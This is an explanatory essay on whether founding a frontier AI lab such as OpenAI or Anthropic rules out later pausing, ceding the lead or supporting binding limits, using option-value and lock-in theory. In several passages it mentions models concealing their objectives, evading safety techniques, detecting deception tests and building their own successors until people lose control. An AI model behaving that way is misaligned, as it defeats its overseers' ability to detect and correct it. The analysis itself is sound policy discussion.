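# Does founding a frontier AI company rule out changing strategy later? The records of OpenAI and Anthropic

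## What would it mean for an AI lab to change strategy?

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Some founders of these companies already believed that advanced AI could kill a great many people, or everyone. They expected to be able to change course if the evidence called for it, by stopping, giving way to a more careful group, or supporting a halt that covered everybody. Critics argue that founding the company ruled out those choices, because a company acquires investors, customers, staff and rivals, all of whom make it harder to change course. Defenders answer that someone without a lab has nothing to pause and little influence over how others build AI.

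The dispute is mostly about two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. It released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and now sells its models through a for-profit arm. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, states that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

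### What a frontier lab does

To train a model, a lab feeds it huge amounts of text, images and practice problems and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean). Claude now does a good part of this work. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, though people still chose most of the research questions.

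Better models have come mainly from more compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses to train and run them. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. A dollar buys only about 49% more chip performance each year, so labs have covered most of the growth by spending more, and training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. On that trend, a lab that held its training compute level for two years would have one twenty-fifth as much as its rivals. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build and needs an estimated $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the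 third quarter of 2026 alone.

Some of the people in charge of this spending think it could end very badly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His company warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could do widespread harm before anyone intervened, and Anthropic admitted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. People could also use an obedient model for harmful biology or attacks on infrastructure. Favaro and Clark add the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Rare faults in today's models might then compound over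 generations until people lost control. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) noted that in December 2025 OpenAI had called the same prospect potentially dangerous if researchers did not share what they knew about it.

### Four ways to change course

An AI lab changes strategy when it goes from building as fast as its rivals to halting, giving up its lead, or supporting limits that bind it. Whether the change is wise depends a good deal on how far ahead the lab is, how fast the field is moving, and whether new capabilities help attackers more than defenders.

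In a **unilateral pause**, one lab stops training more capable models while its rivals continue. The idea has had wide support in principle. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Suppose a lab finds that its newest model is hiding its objectives, and needs four months to fix the fault. If the lab has a six-month lead, it can pause, fix the fault and resume while still ahead. With only a one-month lead, it falls behind after the first month, and for the rest of the pause the world's most capable model belongs to a rival that may have the same fault and may not have looked for it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts safety strategies along these lines. In one, a leading company can use a lead of two to nine months for safety work. In another,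 the company has little interest in that work, and a small team inside it does what it can with a limited share of the compute.

The faster AI progresses, the further a lab that pauses falls behind. Favaro and Clark report that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. During a six-month pause, a rival's models would advance to tasks 1.8 times as long on the slower trend and 2.8 times as long on the faster one. Favaro and Clark conclude that a unilateral pause could happen immediately but "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. This conclusion suits a company near the front, and it rests on a guess that a halt by the leading lab would not itself push governments to act.

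**Ceding the lead** means letting a rival move ahead, or joining its project, when a lab could have stayed in front. OpenAI promised a version of this in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, typically once that project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

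The balance of attack and defence matters a great deal here. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than defenders could patch them. When attackers have that sort of advantage, whoever holds the best model first decides whether defenders get a head start. Giving way to a careless rival could then be disastrous, though giving way to an equally careful one would do little harm. If defence has the upper hand, spreading the best models widely looks much safer. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research and that everyone else should have access to it. His plan makes most sense if defence has the advantage. Howard does not want to slow frontier research at all and addressed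 the plan to those who say they do. He argued that the frontier would stand still by definition and that power would not become concentrated in one place. In practice, the frontier would still move each time a follower used the model to overtake its owner. Amodei is more pessimistic about what others would do with the technology. In July 2026, as Willison recounted, he stressed the danger that authoritarian governments would build models stronger than American ones, and that people would use models for cyber and biological attacks.

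In a **coordinated slowdown**, several labs or countries slow or stop together, with some way to check that each has done so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the standard puzzle in which each party would prefer that all hold back, but does better by continuing, whatever the others do. The usual solution is an agreement with inspection. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for such an agreement. Favaro and Clark write that it would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, a way for each to verify that the others had stopped, and agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

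Whether a verified slowdown is realistic depends on how much time there is to arrange it. Arms-control treaties with inspection took decades, because both the equipment and the trust had to be developed. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a proposal for a verified US-Chinese slowdown that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, and Greenblatt's most ambitious plan also assumes about ten years. Governments can set up inspection before slowing down if AI systems are ten years from building their own successors, but if that is only two years away, waiting for inspection would in effect mean not slowing down. Slowing down without inspection is also risky, because a developer that trained in secret while the others kept their word would take the lead. A gigawatt data centre is hard to hide, but an inspector looking at the building cannot tell whether the chips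 inside are training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

A lab can also **support laws that bind itself**. A law removes the penalty for going first, at least among the companies it covers. Some American states already have such laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the legislators behind three of them, treated recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies as a warning shot. The difficulty is that some developers are beyond the law's reach. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months in October 2026, and the leading open-weight model came from the Chinese company Z.ai. On that measure, American labs would stay ahead if a law delayed them by three months, but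 might not if it delayed them by a year. Losing that lead should worry a lab more if it thinks attack is easier than defence.

### How a lab loses a choice

A lab may be unable to make one of these switches, able to make it only with heavy losses, or no longer willing to make it. People on both sides of the argument say that a lab "can't stop" without distinguishing between these cases.

Some choices do disappear. A lab in third place has no lead to cede, and no lab can carry out a coordinated slowdown by itself. Founders who lose control of the votes cannot order a halt. Anthropic's seven co-founders have kept control through a company they own, which holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The exception is the election of a majority of the board, which falls to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees. Mowshowitz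 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Either way, people inside the company have the power to stop training.

Using that power could still be expensive. Anthropic has promised to pay for vast amounts of computing capacity, while its customers may leave whenever they like. Kahn (2026) pointed out this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, when the company published its accounts. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A pause in training would not immediately end sales of existing models, so its cost would depend on how quickly customers moved to something better. A lab that went bankrupt by pausing could not pause again, and its rivals might then take on its staff and chips.

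OpenAI's promise to step aside is an example of a choice that a lab no longer seems to want. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles the company published in April 2026 left out the promise. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the mission statement in the company's annual filings had already shrunk by 2024 to a single sentence that did not mention safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the loss of the word "safely" to the company's for-profit restructuring.

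A change of mind need not be a bad sign. The Charter's promise was written for a situation in which one careful project was nearing the goal, and a lab with several close rivals, none of which it trusts, could reasonably decide that the promise no longer fits. The worry is that the lab changed its mind because of its position as a company rather than because of the evidence. Outsiders will find that hard to judge. They can read contracts and voting rules, but they can't see whether a lab is willing to change course until the occasion arises. Favaro and Clark wrote that they expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called this "an option they don't actually plan to take", in remarks carried by Outlook Business. Nobody has yet built the means of verification that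 Anthropic's condition requires, so events haven't shown who is right.

### Founding and the decisions that followed

Founding a company is a separate decision from taking investment, selling products, signing compute contracts or listing shares, and years can pass between them. Anthropic was two years old when it spent that $433 million on compute, a sum it now spends in about four days. Founding a frontier lab evidently does not settle when it lists, or on what terms. Anthropic first filed confidential papers for a share listing in June 2026, which it said gave it "the option to go public" (quoted in Michigan Public, *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, 2026). On 18 November it priced the shares at $83 and sold about 956 million new ones, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is more than five years older and still has no public shareholders.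 It has moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Founding a frontier lab may still settle some later choices in advance. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI turned out, that advocacy alone would not be enough, and that it expected to need substantial resources. On that view, founding a lab creates choices, because only a leading lab can use its lead or give it up. But to stay at the frontier, a lab's compute has to keep pace with a trend of fivefold growth a year, which no founder can pay for out of savings. Anyone who starts a lab to be at the frontier has therefore committed to taking outside money, but can still decide how much control to sell, how much computing capacity to promise to buy, and whether to list the company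 on a stock exchange. If those terms were what later limited the labs, the founders could have kept more freedom by agreeing to different ones, and future founders still could, but a different share structure would not have helped much if the limits came from the pace of the race.

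## How can an early decision remove later choices?

A founder who plans to stop if the evidence turns bad is relying on being able to act on what they learn later. Economists call the worth of that ability "option value". In the 1970s, while studying forests and wilderness, they first worked out how an irreversible decision destroys it. They later applied the same reasoning to companies.

### The value of waiting

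Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that someone could either develop or preserve. A developer cannot restore a wilderness, but someone who leaves it alone can still build there next year, when they may know more about what it is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average, as they often do, choose the irreversible course too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

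Some invented figures show why. Suppose a road through a forest is worth 10 if the forest is ordinary and -8 if it is precious, with equal odds. Building now is worth 1 on average. Waiting a year loses 1 in use of the road, so a road built then would be worth 9 or -9, for an average of 0. A planner who looks only at averages builds now. But if a survey during the year will show which kind of forest it is, the planner can wait, build only if the forest is ordinary, and expect 4.5. All of that 4.5 comes from being able to act on the survey. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the decision is hard to undo, and there is something to learn by waiting.

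Companies face the same problem. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) observes that firms cannot recover most of what they invest, and that they can usually delay investing. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed the point in a 1994 book that became the standard treatment. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examines how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to the one that he and Arrow had described. A firm that invests gives up the chance to wait for more information. Pindyck (2005) counts that lost chance as a sunk cost, just as relevant as the direct cost of a machine or a factory. A project therefore has to do more than break even, because its return must also cover the value of the option the firm gave up.

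The theory fits an AI lab imperfectly. Founders can legally reverse the founding by closing the company, but the techniques it published, the people it trained and the competitors it provoked would remain. The theory also holds most firmly for all-or-nothing decisions, whereas a lab's founders commit in stages.

A bigger difficulty is how people learn. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information about the consequences arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. A forest survey fits that assumption, but research on dangerous AI models may not if only people with access to the most capable models can do it. In that case, someone who waits instead of founding a lab would learn less, so waiting would be worth less. How much less depends on what outsiders can learn from existing labs, through what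 the labs publish and whom they let in.

### How companies get stuck

In *Commitment* (1991), the business economist Pankaj Ghemawat described four reasons companies' strategies tend to persist. Lock-in keeps a company on a course in which it has invested massively. Lock-out prevents a company from ever returning to opportunities it passed up. Lags require a company to stay with a strategy until it has had time to produce results. Inertia is a company's tendency to preserve the status quo.

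Lock-in can happen even when everyone decides sensibly. Suppose a lab has spent $10 billion on a data centre that will earn another $5 billion if the lab keeps training new models, and would sell for $2 billion if it stopped. Nobody would build it again on those terms, but the $10 billion is gone either way, and the lab does $3 billion better by carrying on. Stopping would make financial sense only if someone offered the lab that $3 billion. Safety may be a good enough reason to give up the money, but stopping would have cost the lab nothing before it built anything.

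The size of this effect depends on what else the equipment can be used for. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which have little use besides fishing. AI chips are more adaptable. A lab that stops training can use its chips to run its existing models for customers, or rent the chips to someone else, so it loses less than the owner of an idle fishing boat. But the most likely renter is another AI company, and a lab that pauses and rents its chips to a rival may speed up the work it stopped doing.

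A large data centre takes two years to build, so a lab has to decide how much capacity it will want long before it knows whether the evidence will support using it. If a warning comes in the second year, the lab owes money for a building that has not yet earned anything.

Lock-in can also build up gradually. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) described a three-stage process centred on self-reinforcing mechanisms, in which each step along a path makes the next more attractive, until the organisation has few alternatives left. A frontier lab has an obvious mechanism of this kind. Better models attract customers and investment, that money buys compute, and the compute produces better models. On this account, founding a lab is an early step, and founders have some time to choose differently before a later step closes off the alternatives, though they may not notice when that time ends. Sydow and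 colleagues also considered how organisations break out of lock-in, so they did not regard it as permanent.

According to *Investors Meet Dynamic Strategy*, Ghemawat argued that commitment is the key to competitive advantage but can leave a firm vulnerable to rapid and disruptive change. This trade-off is awkward for founders who want to work at the frontier and remain free to leave it.

### Inertia and escalation

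The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained inertia, the last of Ghemawat's causes, as a result of selection. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that perform reliably and can give a rational account of what they do. Organisations achieve this by reproducing the same structures and routines every day, so those that survive are hard to change. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) formalises this argument and proves that, in a closed population of organisations, the median level of structural inertia rises over time. Selection favours inertia more strongly when organisations are intricate and when their structure is opaque.

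This is a deduction from assumptions, and frontier AI isn't a closed population, since people can leave one lab and start another, as Anthropic's founders did. But the selection argument still applies in a simple form. If five of ten labs pause after a serious warning that proves false, the labs at the frontier when the next warning comes will mostly be the five that carried on. A leading lab is then less likely to stop, even though nobody at any of the ten has changed their mind.

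People may also cling to a failing plan because they chose it. The psychologist Barry Staw called this escalation of commitment. In his 1976 experiment, 240 students played a financial officer at an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and others learned that a previous officer had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. The students who had chosen a division themselves and then watched it fail gave it the most money.

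Later experiments have given the idea less support. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the same scenario with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising division. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment and Regret Aversion*, ran it with 400 people online. After bad results, those who had made the first choice gave their division $8.4 million on average, against $7.0 million from those who had inherited that choice. After good results, the averages were $11.5 million and $9.0 million. People favoured their own earlier decision, but they gave less after bad results than after good ones, and the extra commitment that Staw attributed to being responsible for a failure did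 not appear.

Spending imaginary money for a few minutes at a screen is very different from running a company, but Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied a real case, the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island. The local electricity company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost passed $5 billion, and the company abandoned the plant, which had never begun operating, under an agreement with New York State. One notorious project cannot show how often companies behave this way. It does show that a company can abandon a project after spending billions of dollars on it, although in this case that took negotiations with a state government.

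The experiments give little reason to assume that founders will ignore bad news about their own labs. Selection and unpaid bills are better reasons to doubt that a lab will stop, because they affect even people who read the evidence correctly.

### When giving up a choice helps

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that losing a choice can also be a gain, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw examples of this in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

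His main example is the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for it, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the buyer gets the house for $16,000, because the bet has left him unable to pay more without taking a loss.

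The trick works only if the seller can see the bet. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility". The trick also fails if the seller has made a similar bet, because then neither can give way and there is no sale.

A lab could commit itself either to racing or to stopping. To commit to racing, it could take on obligations that it can meet only by staying in front, and hope that rivals see this and give up. But rivals with their own investors and suppliers can do the same, and then none of them can stop. To commit to stopping, the lab could make a public, enforceable promise to halt as soon as its main rivals verifiably did. A rival that was willing to halt but afraid of being overtaken would then have less to fear. The lab would lose the option of carrying on after its rivals halted, but it would have a better chance of reaching an agreement. For a founder who wants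 to be able to stop, whether losing a choice is bad therefore depends on whether that choice is stopping or carrying on.

Schelling also noticed that a commitment made by contract may not hold, because the parties can renegotiate it. The seller could offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer from the $5,000 bet. Similarly, a supplier could agree to forgo money that a lab owes it, perhaps because a government compensates the supplier. Renegotiating is harder if the buyer has made bets with many people, because they all have to agree. It is also harder for a lab that owes money to many suppliers and lenders than for one that owes it all to a single company.

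### An illustrative calculation

These ideas are all relevant to the switching probability, *s*, which is the chance that a lab would actually change strategy if the evidence warranted it. An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on *s*.

Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that having a careful lab at the frontier turns out to be beneficial, in which case founding one is worth +10. There is a 0.4 probability that AI development needs to halt. In that case, a lab that changes strategy is worth +5 because it helps bring about the halt, while a lab that keeps racing is worth -20. Doing something else instead of founding a lab is worth +2 in the first case and +3 in the second.

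Staying out is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average. Founding is worth

6 + 0.4 × (5*s* - 20(1 - *s*)) = 10*s* - 2.

Founding is better than staying out when 10*s* - 2 is more than 2.4, or when *s* is above 0.44. A founder who is certain to switch when necessary gets 8, and one who is certain not to gets -2. The ability to switch is therefore worth up to 10, more than everything else in the calculation combined. Founders can also misjudge *s*. Someone who believes it is 0.9 expects founding to be worth 7, but if lock-in has reduced it to 0.3, founding is worth only 1, less than the 2.4 from staying out.

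The threshold moves a great deal when the other numbers change, one at a time:

| Change to the example | Founding is better if *s* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.44 |
| Probability that a halt is needed is 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Probability that a halt is needed is 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Racing on is worth -10 | 0.07 |
| Racing on is worth -40 | 0.69 |
| Switching is worth 0 | 0.55 |
| A frontier lab in the good world is worth +5 | 0.74 |
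| Staying out is worth -8 when a halt is needed | 0 |

Two people who agree on how likely a lab is to stop can therefore disagree about whether to found one. Someone who thinks a halt will probably be needed should demand strong assurance that the lab would stop, while someone who thinks the danger is small, or that a careful lab does a great deal of good, can accept a lab that will probably never stop.

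The last row matters most. In the original example, a lab that keeps racing leaves the world 23 points worse off than if its founder had stayed out. That is a lot of harm to attribute to one company when others are building the same technology. If rivals would race just as hard without the lab, staying out does not prevent the disaster, and the outsider's score in that world should be negative too. If that score is -8, founding is at least as good as staying out, however unlikely the lab is to switch strategy. The case against founding therefore depends heavily on whether a new lab makes the others go faster.

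The example also assumes that the lab never halts by mistake. Suppose instead that in the good world it stops needlessly a quarter of the time, and that when it does, it achieves only 2, the same as the outsider. The threshold then rises from 0.44 to 0.56. A founder who makes a lab quicker to stop should expect some false alarms and weigh them against the disasters avoided.

### What staying out gives up

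So far the outsider has kept to one decision, but someone who stays out can also change their mind. Ghemawat's term "lock-out" describes how hard that is. According to IESE Insight's *Sunk costs and competitive advantage in the era of digital business*, Nokia lost its dominance in mobile phones this way. By the time the need for smartphones was clear, the company had invested too little, too late, to get back in.

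Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading AI models grows 3.5-fold a year, so a company that waits two years to train one would pay about twelve times as much. A newcomer also needs experienced researchers and a place in the queue for chips. At least one late entrant, Anthropic, has succeeded, though its founders had the advantage of having worked at OpenAI.

In the same example, suppose the outsider waits to find out which world they are in and founds a lab only in the good one. If a late lab were worth the full 10, waiting would yield 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, and founding at once would be better only if *s* were above 0.92. If a late lab were worth only 4, waiting would yield 3.6 and the threshold would be 0.56. If it were worth no more than the 2 that the outsider could achieve in other ways, the option to enter late would add nothing and the threshold would return to 0.44.

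All three figures depend on an outsider being able to tell in time which scenario is real. If only people inside frontier labs can tell, an outsider learns nothing useful by waiting, so cheap late entry is not a reason to wait.

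## Why did people who feared AI found companies to build it?

The founders of both labs believed that other people would build advanced AI whether or not they did. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The message appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection on the forum LessWrong. Most of the emails in it became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). People in a lawsuit pick the documents that help them, so the collection is not a neutral sample. But the founders wrote most of these emails years before the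 suit, and several are unflattering to the people who wrote them.

### A counterweight to Google

Google owned DeepMind, the London lab that Demis Hassabis ran. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was worried about who would control the technology as well as about accidents. Greg Brockman proposed distributing it widely, writing that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

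In December, OpenAI (2015) argued publicly that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. As a non-profit, OpenAI would not need to earn a return. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

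The founders also tried to protect their later choices. Altman first planned for a foundation with five governors to own the technology, and for researchers to receive a financial reward that did not depend on what they built. Shortly before the launch, he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. He told Musk that they would "aggressively support all regulation". He also had a letter about regulation ready but wanted to publish it only once the lab was under way.

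Money was a problem from the start. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever others did not. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that a lab that could not seriously compete with Google but still published its research might be "making things worse", because Google could copy each advance and apply it on a much larger scale. Karpathy thought that becoming a for-profit company would bring in investment, but that investors might push OpenAI in the wrong directions. The founders had wanted to rival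 Google and stay free of financial pressure, and it was getting hard to see how they could do both.

OpenAI's founders planned from early on to become less open. OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy of its announcement that Ariel Conn posted on launch day as *OpenAI Announced* (2015). The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that releasing everything could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed ("Yup"). Sutskever wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

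OpenAI later published less, as its founders had foreseen. This change of course is only weak evidence that a lab would stop when it should, because keeping discoveries secret is also good for business.

### Why Anthropic wanted its own frontier models

Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI at least partly because they were concerned about the risks of AGI and about how OpenAI was operating, according to ITPro's *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be*. Those concerns explain why they left but not why they started a company, since they could have gone to a university or campaigned for regulation. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two years after the founding, gives the fullest explanation of why they built their own models.

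The argument begins with the claim that large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly as they grow, so a finding about a small model may not hold for a large one. Some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only with a capable model. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to produce compelling evidence, which Anthropic expected would require using large models. Paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to examine its inner workings and retrain it.

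If Anthropic was right, anyone who waits outside the race gives up information, which is the exception Hanemann identified in the theory of option value. The claim was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because outsiders can now examine and retrain open-weight models that are only some months behind the best closed ones. A frontier lab still encounters new dangers first, and those months could matter a great deal if AI systems start building their own successors. But much of the research Anthropic had in mind no longer requires founding a company.

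Anthropic acknowledged that safety research at the frontier could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. But too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. The company generally did not publish its capabilities research. It also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

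Defenders of the company also argue that a frontier lab has more influence than an outsider. It can show that a safeguard is affordable, which makes it harder for rivals to refuse it, and governments may listen more closely to a company that builds the technology. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that labs are well placed to set an example in evaluating danger, to share credible evidence of it and to support appropriate regulation. He pointed out that these would also help restrain AI development, so someone who wants a slowdown might do more for it from inside a lab. A company's warning about its own product is easier to believe because the company has something to lose, but the warning is less convincing if the rules the company asks for would hurt its competitors more.

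Andy Matuschak found the 2023 essay unpersuasive. In his notes on it, *Anthropic*, he wrote that the company had not discussed how its own incentives, and those of its founders, funders and employees, would all favour going faster. If Anthropic claimed that it would resist those incentives, he wrote, it needed to explain how. He added that it had not explained why other labs would take notice of its safety work.

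### What Anthropic said it would do in the worst case

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe, and described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough to make AI safe. The main dangers are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in international power, and what Anthropic does matters less. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific work can prevent it. Anthropic expected to be most useful here, by identifying risks and spreading safer ways to train models. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

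The company said in advance that in that last case it would provide as much evidence as it could that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act together to prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem turned out to be extremely hard but solvable, the effort could go into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime".

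This was a promise to change strategy, and the change it described was closest to a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic did not promise to stop training its own models while it tried to persuade everyone else, and it did not say how much evidence would be enough. It did plan to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards, and these commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

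It may also be hard to tell when the promise applies. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A new model that passes every test for deception may be honest, or it may have detected the tests and hidden its deception. Anthropic hoped to distinguish the two through interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is computing from its internal numbers, and called this "a big, risky bet".

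Anthropic wrote that it should always act on the assumption that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In practice, this allowed it to keep training larger models, because it expected to get the evidence from them. It is coherent for a company to build AI to find out whether it should stop, but the company may become locked in before it finds out.

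### Buying a seat on the board

A person could gain influence over a frontier lab without founding it. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy (2017) was frank that it was paying for influence, writing that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned, much as the founders had, that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

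In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Ben Hoffman (2017) calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement of its claim to be a safety project. The two organisations were already close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. These ties may have made OpenAI more willing to listen to Karnofsky, but they also made it harder for him to judge the lab as an outsider would.

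According to a message to Musk from his associate Shivon Zilis, Altman said that September Karnofsky was "irked" by a plan to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company and might give more if it remained a non-profit. Zilis wrote that Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm anyway, and its draft announcement listed Karnofsky as one of eight directors. By then OpenAI expected to need "many billions of dollars", so a donor giving $10 million a year had little to bargain with.

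Karnofsky held the seat for a few years. One participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but thought it hard to establish what difference any one director makes. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but these accounts don't identify any. The grant had an end date and a review before any renewal, and Open Philanthropy had little at stake in the company, so it could leave far more easily than a founder could. Having so little at stake also meant it had little power there.

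### "Better us than them"

The founders' other reasons rested on the thought that if somebody is going to build dangerous technology, it should be somebody careful. Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted with some scorn. The company reasoned that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

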